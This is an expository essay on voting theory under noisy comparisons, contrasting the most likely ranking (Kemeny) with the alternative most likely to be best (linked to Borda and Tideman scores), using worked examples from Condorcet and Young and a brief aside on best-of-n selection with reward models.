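# Estimating the single best response versus the full ranking from noisy comparisons

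## What are the most likely winner and the most likely ranking?

Noisy comparisons between options can be used to estimate which option is best or how all of them rank from best to worst. Which estimate matters depends on the user. Someone who asks a language model for a cover letter wants one good letter, and does not care whether the fourth-best draft was better than the fifth. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) starts from a similar case, EteRNA, an online game whose players design RNA molecules and vote on the designs. The biochemists behind it want a stable design for a specific molecule and will use only one. But a search engine's users read down a page of results, so its operators need the full ranking. The option that comes first in the most likely ranking can differ from the option most likely to be best.

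### A true order and fallible votes

The idea that votes can estimate anything goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher who published a treatise on probability and voting in 1785. Condorcet believed that one choice is objectively best for society, another second-best, and so on down, and that voters sometimes misperceive this order. That is how the economist Peyton Young, who revived the argument two centuries later, describes the premise: Young (1990), in *Condorcet's theory of voting*, concludes from it that a voting rule should aim at the alternative most likely to be best. (An alternative is any one of the options under comparison, and $m$ is the number of them.)

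Most modern voting theorists, unlike Condorcet, treat disagreement as a clash of preferences, so the purpose of a vote is a fair compromise and nobody's ballot is mistaken. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, defends Condorcet's premise for cases where people agree about the objective but disagree about the means. For example, the members of a central bank's board may all want the highest long-run growth and still differ over whether to raise interest rates. This restriction seems right, because if voters disagree purely about taste, no vote can be wrong and "most likely to be best" has no meaning.

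Turning the premise into a calculation requires a noise model, a rule that gives the probability of each possible set of votes under each possible truth. The likelihood of a candidate truth is the probability of the observed votes if that truth holds. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the candidate truth with the highest likelihood.

Young works through the simplest case. A hundred people choose between alternatives a and b, each of them is right 60% of the time, and the vote comes out 55 for a and 45 for b. If a is really better, then 55 people judged correctly and 45 did not, which has probability

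$$\frac{100!}{55!\,45!}\;0.6^{55}\;0.4^{45}.$$

If b is better, the exponents swap. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the factorials and leaves $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, so the votes are about 58 times as probable if a is better. The ratio depends only on the ten-vote margin, so a 15–5 vote among twenty people would be equally strong evidence.

To turn the likelihoods into a probability that a is better, one also needs to know how plausible a and b were before the vote. If they were equally plausible, Bayes' rule turns the ratio of 58 into a probability of 98.3% for a. Young seems to confuse likelihood with probability a page later. He takes a jury of twelve who all vote to convict, with each juror right with probability 0.6 and guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand, and puts the probability that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand. But $0.4^{12}$,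 about one in 60,000, is the probability that twelve jurors would all convict an innocent person. The probability that they would all convict a guilty person is $0.6^{12}$, about one in 460. The ratio of these two probabilities leaves the defendant roughly one chance in 130 of being innocent.

### Three or more alternatives

With more than two alternatives, the data are pairwise tallies, which count, for each pair a and b, the voters who prefer a to b and the voters who prefer b to a. The difference between the two counts is the margin. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) sets out Condorcet's assumptions about how these tallies arise. In each comparison, every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of picking the truly better alternative. A voter's judgements on different pairs are independent, and so are the judgements of different voters. The odds of a correct judgement are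 $r = p/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.6$ gives $r = 1.5$.

Now take any ranking $R$ and suppose that it is the true one. Every pairwise vote either agrees with $R$ (probability $p$) or disagrees with it (probability $1-p$). Suppose $n$ voters judge every pair, which makes $M = n\,m(m-1)/2$ votes in total, and let $s(R)$ be the number of those votes that agree with $R$. The likelihood of $R$ is then

$$C\,p^{\,s(R)}(1-p)^{M-s(R)} \;=\; C\,(1-p)^M\, r^{\,s(R)},$$

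where $C$ collects the factorials. Neither $C$ nor $(1-p)^M$ depends on which ranking one is testing. The likelihood of a ranking is therefore a constant times $r$ raised to the number of votes that agree with it. Since $r$ is greater than 1 whenever $p$ is greater than 1/2, the most likely ranking is the one with the most agreeing votes, whatever the exact value of $p$.

The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Textbooks usually define it as choosing the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance from the voters' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The two definitions are equivalent because the agreeing and disagreeing votes always add up to $M$.

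An example of Young's has thirteen voters and three alternatives. The voters prefer a to b by 8 to 5, b to c by 11 to 2, and c to a by 7 to 6. The majorities run in a circle, and no ranking can respect all three of them. The likelihoods are still perfectly well defined. The ranking abc (a first, then b, then c) agrees with the 8 votes for a over b, the 11 for b over c and the 6 for a over c, which makes 25 out of 39. Here are all six rankings, with likelihoods and probabilities worked out for $p = 0.6$:

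| Ranking | Agreeing votes | Likelihood relative to abc | Probability, if all six were equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 25 | 1 | 55.0% |
| bca | 23 | 0.44 | 24.5% |
| bac | 22 | 0.30 | 16.3% |
| cab | 17 | 0.04 | 2.1% |
| acb | 16 | 0.03 | 1.4% |
| cba | 14 | 0.01 | 0.6% |

So abc is the most likely ranking. Young gives a shortcut for three alternatives. When the majorities form a cycle, deleting the narrowest majority (here c over a, 7 to 6) leaves the most likely ranking.

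The value of $p$ changes how confident one should be in the ranking abc but doesn't change the order of the table. At $p = 0.55$, abc is one and a half times as likely as bca, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 81 times as likely.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one by a majority. Young's thirteen voters do not produce one, since each alternative loses to another. When there is a Condorcet winner, it always heads the most likely ranking. If a ranking places it below first, swapping it with the alternative directly above changes the order of only that pair. A majority favours the change, so the number of agreeing votes goes up. Repeating the swap moves the Condorcet winner to the top.

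The Borda score of an alternative is the total number of pairwise votes it receives against all the others. Jean-Charles de Borda introduced it as a points system. With $m$ alternatives, a voter's first choice gets $m-1$ points, the second gets $m-2$, and so on down to 0 for the last. The two definitions agree because an alternative's points on a ballot equal the number of alternatives ranked below it. For the thirteen voters, a scores 8 + 6 = 14, b scores 5 + 11 = 16 and c scores 7 + 2 = 9. Borda's method therefore puts b first, although abc is the most likely ranking.

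Borda's method can also fail to select a Condorcet winner. Condorcet himself objected to this with an example that Young reproduces. Eighty-one voters rank three candidates, and Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, so Paul wins on Borda score, 109 to 101. Condorcet thought this absurd. In his view, the points method mixes votes that compare Peter with Paul and votes that compare either of them with Jack, and only the first kind bears on which of the two is better.

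### When each vote is a whole ranking

The derivation above assumes that a voter judges every pair independently, so she will sometimes prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With three alternatives, such a cycle occurs with probability $p(1-p)$, or 24% of the time at $p = 0.6$. Real ballots usually rule out cycles by asking for a ranking. Grossi points out that a voter's pairwise judgements cannot both be independent and always form a ranking, and he follows Young in not requiring a ranking.

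The other way out is the Mallows model, in which each vote is a complete ranking whose probability falls by a factor $r$ for every pair it orders differently from the true ranking. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, write the probability of a vote $V$, given a true ranking $W$, as

$$\Pr(V \mid W) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\varphi^{K(V,W)},$$

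where $K(V,W)$ is the Kendall tau distance, $\varphi$ is the same thing as $1/r$, and $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Procaccia and colleagues describe a procedure that produces such votes: draw each pairwise judgement independently, as before, and start the whole ballot again whenever the result contains a cycle.

Throwing out the cyclic ballots slightly changes what $p$ means. With three alternatives and $p = 0.6$, a Mallows voter still orders neighbours in the true ranking correctly 60% of the time, but she orders the best and worst alternatives correctly about 66% of the time. This doesn't affect the estimate of the ranking, because $Z$ is the same for every true ranking. The likelihood over all voters is again a constant times $r$ to the number of agreeing votes, so the most likely ranking is again the Kemeny ranking for any $r$ above 1.

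### The most likely winner

Suppose now that we only want to identify the best alternative. The hypothesis that the true ranking is abc fixes the probability of every possible set of votes, but the hypothesis that a is best does not, because it leaves the order of the others open. With $m$ alternatives, it covers $(m-1)!$ rankings, which is two for three alternatives and 362,880 for ten. The observed votes have a separate likelihood under each of these rankings, so to calculate their probability if a is best, we have to assign each ranking a weight and average the likelihoods.

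The weights come from a prior, a probability for each ranking before anyone votes. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr(a \text{ is best} \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \sum_{R\,:\,a \text{ is first}} \Pr(\text{votes} \mid R)\,\Pr(R).$$

Nearly everyone in this literature assumes a uniform prior, meaning that all $m!$ rankings are equally likely beforehand; Procaccia and colleagues call this the standard assumption. The terms $\Pr(R)$ are then equal and cancel, so the probability that a is best is proportional to the sum of $r^{s(R)}$ over all rankings that start with a. The most likely winner is the alternative with the largest such sum. In the thirteen-voter example, a comes first in two rankings, abc with 25 agreeing votes and acb with 16, so its sum is $r^{25} + r^{16}$. At $p = 0.6$, the probability that a is best is about 56%, the sum of the table entries for these two rankings.

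One can compare the likelihoods of single rankings without a prior, but the most likely winner depends on one. This is why Azari Soufiani and colleagues class it as a Bayesian estimator, even though other authors speak of maximum likelihood. A uniform prior is a reasonable default when nothing distinguishes the alternatives. It is harder to justify when, for instance, one of the RNA designs comes from a player with a long record of good ones.

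Best-of-n selection is a single-winner procedure for language models. It draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and keeps the response with the highest score (here n is the number of responses, not voters). The scores come from a reward model, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as a function from a prompt and a response to a real number, with higher numbers for preferable responses. Developers commonly build one by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single number, and training the result on people's choices between pairs of responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these choices are noisy and differ between annotators. The usual training method assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between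 their true scores. Reward models are also used to train language models. Lambert (2025), in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps in which developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

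## How can they name different winners?

The most likely winner is the alternative with the largest total likelihood across the rankings that put it first, and it can have the largest total without being first in the most likely ranking. This happens when it is first in several fairly likely rankings, while its rival is first in one very likely ranking and some very unlikely ones. Condorcet's 1785 treatise, usually called the *Essai*, contains such an election.

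### Condorcet's sixty voters

Sixty voters compare three alternatives. They prefer b to a by 37 to 23, c to a by 31 to 29, and c to b by 31 to 29. Since c beats both others, it is the Condorcet winner. These tallies would result if 31 voters ranked the alternatives cba, 23 ranked them abc, and 6 ranked them bac. On these ballots, c is the first choice of a majority, and only six voters put b first.

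There are 180 pairwise votes in all, and the six possible rankings agree with the following numbers of them:

| Alternative in first place | Rankings and agreeing votes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | acb 83, abc 81 | $r^{83} + r^{81}$ |
| b | bca 97, bac 95 | $r^{97} + r^{95}$ |
| c | cba 99, cab 85 | $r^{99} + r^{85}$ |

The ranking cba, with c at the top, agrees with the most votes, so it is the most likely ranking at every $p$ above 1/2. Finding the most likely winner requires comparing the weights in the last column, and the result depends on $p$. The percentages below are an original calculation from these weights, assuming all six rankings are equally likely beforehand.

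| $p$ | a is best | b is best | c is best | cba is the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 23.3% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 22.9% |
| 0.55 | 3.0% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 39.0% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

At $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.55$, b is more likely to be best than c, even though c beats it head to head and heads the most likely ranking. To find where the lead changes hands, set the weights of b and c equal and divide by $r^{85}$, which gives

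$$r^{14} + 1 = r^{12} + r^{10}.$$

The only solution above 1 is $r \approx 1.253$, or $p \approx 0.556$. At that point b and c each have a 49% chance of being best.

The value of $p$ estimated from the votes is close to this point. If cba is the true ranking, 99 of the 180 judgements were correct, and the votes are most probable when $p$ is 99/180, or 0.55. So someone could accept cba as the best estimate of the ranking, use it to estimate the voters' accuracy, and get a value of $p$ for which b is the better guess for first place.

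Response b does so well because it has to come out ahead in only one close contest to be best, while c has to come out ahead in two. For c to be best, it must really be better than both a and b, and both votes were nearly tied. For b to be best, it must really be better than c, which beat it by two votes, and better than a, which it beat by fourteen.

At $p = 0.55$, cba is the most likely ranking, with a probability of 44.5%, but b is more likely than c to be best. Before the vote, cba and cab are equally likely, so half of c's chance of being best comes from cab. But cab puts a above b, which the voters rejected by 37 to 23, and its probability falls to 2.7%. The two rankings that start with b differ only in the order of a and c, on which the voters were almost evenly split, so both remain plausible, with bca at 29.8% and bac at 20.0%. Together they exceed the total for the two rankings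 that start with c.

Procaccia and colleagues explain Young's version of the effect similarly, writing that when $p$ is close to 1/2, the most likely ranking is the only one with significant probability among those that share its first alternative. This describes the sixty voters well at $p = 0.55$ but poorly at $p = 0.51$, where cab still has a probability of 13.1%. As $p$ approaches 1/2, all six rankings become almost equally likely, and b then leads for a reason involving averages, explained below.

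Under both noise models described so far, the fact that a majority of voters ranked c first matters only through its effect on the pairwise tallies. The same tallies of 37–23, 31–29 and 31–29 also result if 23 voters rank the alternatives acb, 23 bca, 8 cba and 6 bac, although only eight of these sixty voters put c first and 29 put b first. Every ranking agrees with the same number of pairwise votes in both elections, so the probabilities are the same. Anyone who thinks c's majority in the first election should count for more probably believes that people judge their first choice more carefully than the rest, and would need a noise model in which they do.

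### The Borda score and the remaining sum

The weight of an alternative can be split into two factors, and the split works for any number of alternatives. Take any ranking that puts a first. All the votes for a over another alternative agree with it, however it orders the others. The number of these votes is a's Borda score, $B(a)$. The rest of the agreeing votes are about pairs that do not include a. Write $Q$ for an order of the other $m-1$ alternatives and $s(Q)$ for the number of votes that agree with $Q$. The weight of a is then

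$$W(a) \;=\; \sum_{Q} r^{\,B(a)+s(Q)} \;=\; r^{\,B(a)} \sum_{Q} r^{\,s(Q)}.$$

For the sixty voters, the Borda scores are 52 for a, 66 for b and 62 for c, and the weights are

$$W(a) = r^{52}(r^{31}+r^{29}), \qquad W(b) = r^{66}(r^{31}+r^{29}), \qquad W(c) = r^{62}(r^{37}+r^{23}).$$

The second factor is the same for a and b, so b is always more likely to be best than a. Compared with c, b has a Borda term that is larger by a factor of $r^4$, but c has the larger remaining sum. The exponents in that sum add up to 60 in both cases, and a sum of two powers with a fixed total exponent grows as the exponents move apart, so $r^{37}+r^{23}$ is larger than $r^{31}+r^{29}$ whenever $r$ is above 1. At $p = 0.51$, b's Borda term is 17% larger than c's, and c's remaining sum is only 4% larger than b's. At $p = 0.55$ the two advantages are almost the same size, a factor of 2.23 for b and 2.12 for c.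 At $p = 0.60$ they are 5.1 for b and 7.9 for c, so c is more likely to be best than b.

c gains from a more one-sided vote for b over a, but b always gains more. The 37 votes for b over a count towards b's Borda score. They support both rankings that put b first, since b must be better than a if it is best, but only one of the two rankings that put c first.

The Kemeny rule in effect replaces the remaining sum with its largest term. For c, that term is $r^{37}$, which gives $r^{62} \cdot r^{37} = r^{99}$. For b, it is $r^{31}$, which gives $r^{97}$. The approximation is good for c unless $p$ is very low, because $r^{23}$ is much smaller than $r^{37}$. It is bad for b because the omitted term, $r^{29}$, is nearly as big as $r^{31}$. Omitting the smaller terms doesn't affect the search for the most likely ranking, which is by definition a single term, but it can give the wrong answer if one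 takes the top of that ranking as the estimate of the best alternative.

To see how the comparison changes with $p$, we can calculate how many agreeing votes would make a single ranking as likely as the average of the two rankings that start with b. This number is 96.0 at $p = 0.51$, 96.1 at 0.55 and 96.2 at 0.60. For c, it is 93.0, 95.8 and 97.3 at the same values of $p$. As $p$ approaches 1/2, these numbers approach the plain averages of the agreeing votes, 96 for b and 92 for c, so b wins. As $p$ approaches 1, they approach the maxima, 97 for b and 99 for c, so c wins. With any number of alternatives, the average leads to the Borda score and the maximum leads to the Kemeny ranking.

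### Voters barely better than chance

When $p$ is close enough to 1/2, the alternative most likely to be best is the one with the highest Borda score. To prove it, write $r = 1+\delta$ and let $\delta$ be very small. Then $r^s$ is $1 + s\delta$ plus terms in $\delta^2$ and higher powers. There are $(m-1)!$ orders of the other alternatives, so the remaining sum for a is

$$\sum_Q r^{\,s(Q)} \;=\; (m-1)! \;+\; \delta \sum_Q s(Q) \;+\; O(\delta^2).$$

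Here $O(\delta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\delta^2$.

If $n$ voters judged each pair, $\sum_Q s(Q)$ is the same for every $a$. For any two of the other alternatives, x and y, half of the orders agree with the votes for x over y, and the other half agree with the votes for y over x. The two vote counts add up to $n$, so the pair contributes $n\,(m-1)!/2$ to the total, however one-sided the vote was. There are $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ such pairs, whichever alternative we put first.

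The remaining sums are therefore equal up to terms in $\delta^2$. The Borda terms are not, because $r^{B(a)}$ is $1 + B(a)\,\delta$ to the same accuracy. Multiplying the two factors gives

$$W(a) \;=\; (m-1)!\left[\,1 + \delta\left(B(a) + \frac{n(m-1)(m-2)}{4}\right)\right] + O(\delta^2),$$

and the only part of the first-order term that depends on a is its Borda score. For the sixty voters the fraction equals 30, which turns the Borda scores of 66 and 62 into the averages of 96 and 92.

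Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, credits Young with the result. Procaccia and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers any noise model in which the likelihood of a ranking falls by a constant factor for each vote that disagrees with it. That includes both the independent pairwise judgements and the Mallows model. They also work out a value of $p$ that is certainly close enough. Their proof uses $1/r = 1-\varepsilon$ and shows that the neglected terms add up to at most

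$$\varepsilon^2\,(m-1)!\;2^{\,n\,m(m-1)/2}.$$

Borda scores are whole numbers, so an alternative with a higher score leads by at least $\varepsilon\,(m-1)!$ at first order. This lead is larger than the possible error whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-n\,m(m-1)/2}$.

For sixty voters and three alternatives, this requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $2^{-180}$, which is less than $10^{-54}$. No real group of voters is that close to guessing. But the bound is very conservative, and in Condorcet's example b stays ahead until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.2. The proof shows that the Borda winner is the right choice for some range of $p$ above 1/2, but it barely indicates how wide that range is.

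The range also depends on the votes. The theorem holds the votes fixed and lets $p$ fall towards 1/2. The guaranteed range shrinks as the number of voters grows, so the theorem does not show that the Borda winner is always the best guess at, say, $p = 0.52$. With enough voters, even a small advantage over guessing makes $r$ to the power of a typical margin very large, and the approximation $1 + s\delta$ is no longer accurate.

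If two alternatives share the highest Borda score, their first-order terms are equal, so the smaller terms determine which is more likely to be best. Procaccia and colleagues show that the difference between their probabilities of being best goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1/2, so choosing the wrong one then barely lowers the probability of picking the best alternative.

A more important condition in practice is that every pair must receive the same number of votes. The proof relies on this when it counts $n$ votes for each remaining pair. If some pairs get more votes than others, the same steps lead to a slightly different score, the sum of a's margins over all the other alternatives. When the numbers of votes are equal, this sum ranks the alternatives in the same order as the Borda score. When they are unequal, the raw Borda score can mislead, because an alternative can collect more votes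 simply by appearing in more comparisons. For example, an alternative that wins 30 votes and loses 30 gets a higher raw score than one that wins 20 and loses 5, even though only the second won more votes than it lost.

### Voters who are nearly always right

At the other extreme, when $p$ is close to 1, the most likely winner always stands at the top of a most likely ranking. Let $t(a)$ be the number of agreeing votes of the best ranking that starts with a. The weight $W(a)$ is a sum of $(m-1)!$ terms, the largest of which is $r^{t(a)}$, so

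$$r^{\,t(a)} \;\le\; W(a) \;\le\; (m-1)!\; r^{\,t(a)}.$$

Suppose c heads a Kemeny ranking and b heads none. Then $t(c)$ is larger than $t(b)$ by at least one vote, so $W(c)$ is at least $r \cdot r^{t(b)}$. When $r$ is greater than $(m-1)!$, this exceeds the largest possible value of $W(b)$, so b cannot be the most likely winner. The most likely winner therefore heads a Kemeny ranking, though there may be several such rankings with different alternatives at the top.

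With three alternatives, the two methods cannot disagree, whatever the votes are (apart from ties), if $r$ exceeds 2, which means that voters are right more than two thirds of the time. The required $p$ rises quickly as alternatives are added. It must exceed 6/7 for four alternatives and 0.999997 for ten. With ten, each alternative heads 362,880 rankings, so many slightly worse rankings could in principle outweigh the best one.

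These thresholds assume a lead of one vote. If the best ranking that starts with c leads every ranking with a different first alternative by $D$ votes, then c is the most likely winner whenever $r^D$ exceeds $(m-1)!$. In Condorcet's example the lead is two votes, 99 to 97, so c must be the most likely winner once $r$ passes $\sqrt{2}$, or $p \approx 0.586$. It becomes the most likely winner a little earlier, at $p \approx 0.556$.

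Procaccia and colleagues use this limit to show that the most likely winner is hard to compute. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large set of votes, and they prove that finding only its first alternative is also NP-hard. A fast method of finding the most likely winner at any $p$ would also find that alternative, since one could set $p$ close enough to 1. Such a method is therefore just as unlikely to exist. Near $p = 1/2$ the problem is easy, because computing Borda scores requires only addition.

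In Young's thirteen-voter example, the majorities form a cycle, and the most likely winner changes with $p$, as it does in Condorcet's sixty-voter example. At $p = 0.6$, a heads the most likely ranking and is also the most likely winner. But b has the higher Borda score, and it becomes more likely than a to be best when $p$ falls below about 0.558. The two methods can therefore disagree even when there is no Condorcet winner.

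In Condorcet's example against Borda's method, Paul wins on Borda score although Peter beats him by one vote. The two rankings that start with Peter agree with 170 and 113 of the 243 votes, and the two that start with Paul agree with 169 and 130. Paul is more likely to be best only if $p$ is below about 0.515. The voters' accuracy appears to be much higher than that, because the most likely ranking (Peter, Paul, Jack) agrees with 70% of their votes. At $p = 0.7$, Peter has a 70% chance of being best and Paul has 30%. So Condorcet was right to prefer Peter, at least for voters as accurate as these appear to be. Borda's method is best near $p = 1/2$, but that doesn't justify using it in an election like this one.

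### From Condorcet to Young

Condorcet distinguished the most likely ranking from the alternative most likely to be best. Truchon infers from this that Condorcet was apparently aware that the alternative most likely to be best need not be at the top of the most likely ranking. But Condorcet did not develop the idea. He switched to the majority criterion, under which an alternative that beats each of the others should win. For the sixty voters, this criterion selects c however accurate they are.

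In the abstract of his 1988 article, Young says Condorcet argued that the majority winner is also the alternative most likely to be best, but that this is, strictly speaking, untrue. The sixty voters are a counterexample at any $p$ below 0.556. Condorcet's claim holds for the most likely ranking, which a Condorcet winner always heads, but not for the most likely winner.

It is an easy step to take, partly because of how Condorcet set up the problem. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, translates passages from the preface to the *Essai* where Condorcet turns votes into propositions such as "C is better than A". A consistent set of propositions makes up an opinion, and Condorcet looked for the opinion most likely to be correct. One of his examples also has sixty voters, but in this one C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, while B beats A by 35 to 25. Barnett explains that the most probable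 opinion puts C above B and B above A, and that this implies C should be elected.

In that election the conclusion is correct. The two rankings that start with C agree with 113 and 103 votes, more than any ranking that starts with A or B, so C is the most likely winner at every $p$. But the reasoning does not hold in closer elections. The most probable opinion also includes the proposition that B is better than A, which has no direct bearing on whether C is best. The probability that C is best must also include the opinion that ranks C first and A above B. Condorcet listed only "C is better than A" and "C is better than B" as the propositions in favour of C, so he identified the right event.

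The majority criterion also fits poorly with the emphasis on voters' competence in Condorcet's book. Urken reports in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that Condorcet repeatedly put competence above every other feature of a voting process. The majority criterion ignores competence, even though competence determines who is most likely to be best in the example with the close tallies.

Condorcet and Borda were rivals in the French Academy of Sciences. Borda presented his paper on voting there in 1770, and the Academy published it fourteen years later, while Condorcet was its Secretary. Urken notes that Condorcet had little regard for Borda's scientific work and that the *Essai* discusses it only briefly, without naming him. It would be a guess to say that Condorcet dropped a line of argument because it would have favoured his rival's method, since he would have had to know that the calculation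 leads to the Borda score when voters are barely better than chance.

No one made that connection for two centuries. The *Essai* is 495 pages long, and there was no complete English edition when Urken was writing. Bernard Grofman, a political scientist, conjectured the result in 1981. Young set it out in 1988, using a shortcut that multiplies pairwise probabilities and does not exactly match the sum over rankings. He concluded only that Borda's rule gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative "in some situations", while Condorcet's method remains the correct one for estimating the whole ranking.

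## Does the difference depend on the noise model?

As a shortcut, Young (1988) calculated the probability that c is the best of three alternatives by multiplying the probability that c is better than a by the probability that c is better than b. This is correct only if the two events are independent, and they aren't when the truth is a ranking. Before anyone votes, c has an even chance of being better than each of a and b, so the product is one quarter, but c comes first in a third of the rankings. The products for a, b and c add up to three quarters, because treating the pairs as independent gives the remaining quarter to cycles, such as a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a.

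Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon noticed in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* (2004) that, for this reason, Young's probabilities do not add up to one. Ten years later, Elkind and Shah concluded in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that Young had apparently meant to study one noise model but had calculated with another. They wrote out the second model in full, so readers can check how much of his result depends on the mistake.

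### Rankings and tournaments

In this literature, a tournament specifies which alternative is better in each pair, and it may contain cycles. In the ranking model, the truth is one of the $m!$ rankings. In the tournament model, the truth can be any tournament, all tournaments are equally likely beforehand, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability $p$. The best alternative is the one that is truly better than every other, but many tournaments have no such alternative.

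The true comparisons can form a cycle when people compare alternatives on several qualities at once, which is the case Elkind and Shah have in mind. Suppose designs a, b and c rank in the order abc on stability, bca on cost and cab on speed, and one design is better than another if it ranks higher on most of these criteria. Then a is better than b, b is better than c and c is better than a, even though nobody has made a mistake.

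In the tournament model the pairs really are independent, so Young's multiplication gives the exact answer. Writing $\Delta(a,b)$ for the margin of a over b,

$$\Pr(a \text{ is best} \mid \text{votes}) \;=\; \prod_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+r^{-\Delta(a,b)}}.$$

Each factor is the probability that a is better than one particular rival. Votes on pairs that don't include a have dropped out entirely.

With three alternatives, the two models always agree on which alternative is more likely to be best. The weight of a has the same form in both, except that the tournament model sums over all tournaments among the other alternatives instead of all orders. Here the others form a single pair, whose two possible tournaments are the same as its two possible orders, so the weights are equal. The only difference is that the tournament model also gives some probability to cycles, in which no alternative is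 best. For Condorcet's sixty voters at $p = 0.55$, it gives b 37.8%, c 35.9% and cycles 24%. Leaving out the cycles and rescaling the rest to 100% gives the earlier 49.8% for b and 47.2% for c.

With four alternatives, fixing the best one leaves three others. These three have six possible orders but eight possible tournaments, because two of the tournaments are cycles. With four or more alternatives, the answer can differ between the models.

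### Very noisy and very accurate voters

Young's conclusion about Borda's rule holds despite the error. When $r = 1+\delta$ with $\delta$ tiny, each factor in the product is roughly $\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\Delta(a,b)\right)$. The product then depends on the sum of a's margins, so the Borda winner is again the most likely to be best. When $p$ is close enough to 1/2, the two models can differ only in how they break a tie for the highest Borda score.

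For accurate voters, his conclusion needs correcting. As $r$ grows, the factor for a rival that a beats approaches 1, and the factor for a rival that beats a by $d$ votes is close to $r^{-d}$. So, leaving tied pairs aside, the probability that a is best is about $r^{-T(a)}$, where

$$T(a) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} \max\bigl(0,\,\Delta(b,a)\bigr)$$

is the total of the margins by which a loses. Choosing the alternative with the smallest total is known as Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule. Nicolaus Tideman proposed it as a quick approximation to a rule of Charles Dodgson's, which looks for the alternative that needs the fewest swaps on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner.

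According to Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, Young held instead that when $p$ is close to 1, the most likely winner is the alternative whose weakest comparison is strongest. This rule depends only on each alternative's worst defeat. With three alternatives and no tied pairs, it gives the same answer as Tideman's. Either there is a Condorcet winner, which both rules select, or the majorities form a cycle and each alternative loses exactly once, so its worst defeat is its only defeat.

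With four alternatives, the weakest-comparison rule can make a bad error and select one that loses to all the others. Suppose b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by four votes, and all three beat a by two. Real ballots can produce these margins. The rule selects a because its worst defeat is by two votes and each of the others' is by four. But a loses by six votes in total, and each of the others by only four. At $p = 0.9$, b is 83 times as likely as a to be best under the tournament model, and about 180,000 times as likely under the ranking model.

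The ranking model is harsher on a because its low-noise limit is the Kemeny rule, which also counts inconsistencies elsewhere. Say that a ranking overrides a majority when it puts the loser of the vote above the winner. A Kemeny ranking overrides the smallest total margin. The cheapest ranking with a first has to override everything a lost, and then whatever it takes to put the remaining alternatives in order:

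$$K(a) \;=\; T(a) + F_{-a},$$

where $F_{-a}$ is the smallest total margin that a ranking of the others must override. In the example, $F_{-a}$ is 4, since b, c and d form a cycle, whereas $F_{-b}$ is 0. With three alternatives the second term is always zero, so the Tideman and Kemeny winners are the same. Elkind and Shah remark that the Borda winner coincides with them too in that case, but this is wrong, as Condorcet's sixty voters show.

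They also prove that a Tideman winner is never more than twice as costly as a Kemeny winner. Let a be a Tideman winner and b a Kemeny winner. Then

$$K(a) \;\le\; T(a)+T(b)+F_{-a,b} \;\le\; 2\,T(b)+F_{-b} \;\le\; 2K(b).$$

The first step puts b at the top of the alternatives other than a. The second uses the fact that a has the smallest Tideman total, and that removing an alternative never makes the rest harder to order. The resulting bound concerns margins and constrains probabilities only weakly. If the Kemeny winner's cost is 10 and $r$ is 9, a ranking headed by an alternative with a cost of 20 is three and a half billion times less likely than the winner's.

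### Three voters and four alternatives

Elkind and Shah use three ballots, abcd, dabc and cdba, to show that the models can disagree. The ballots split 2–1 on every pair. Alternative a beats b and c and loses to d, while d beats a and b and loses to c. Both have two wins and one loss, so the tournament model ties them at every $p$. Borda's and Tideman's rules also tie them.

The ranking model prefers d. If d is best, the majorities among the others are a over b, a over c and b over c, which fit the order abc perfectly. If a is best, the others form a cycle, b over c, c over d and d over b, and at least one of those majorities must be mistaken. Adding up the rankings gives

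$$\frac{\Pr(d \text{ is best})}{\Pr(a \text{ is best})} \;=\; \frac{r^2+r+1}{3r},$$

which is above 1 for every $r$ above 1. The table gives the resulting probabilities, with those for the tournament model calculated on the assumption that there is a best alternative.

| Best alternative | Ranking model, $p=0.6$ | Tournament model, $p=0.6$ | Ranking model, $p=0.9$ | Tournament model, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
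| a | 29.2% | 30.0% | 20.6% | 45.0% |
| b | 19.5% | 20.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| c | 20.5% | 20.0% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| d | 30.8% | 30.0% | 69.4% | 45.0% |

The choice of noise model hardly matters at $p = 0.6$ but matters a lot at $p = 0.9$, although three voters who were each right 90% of the time would rarely disagree this much.

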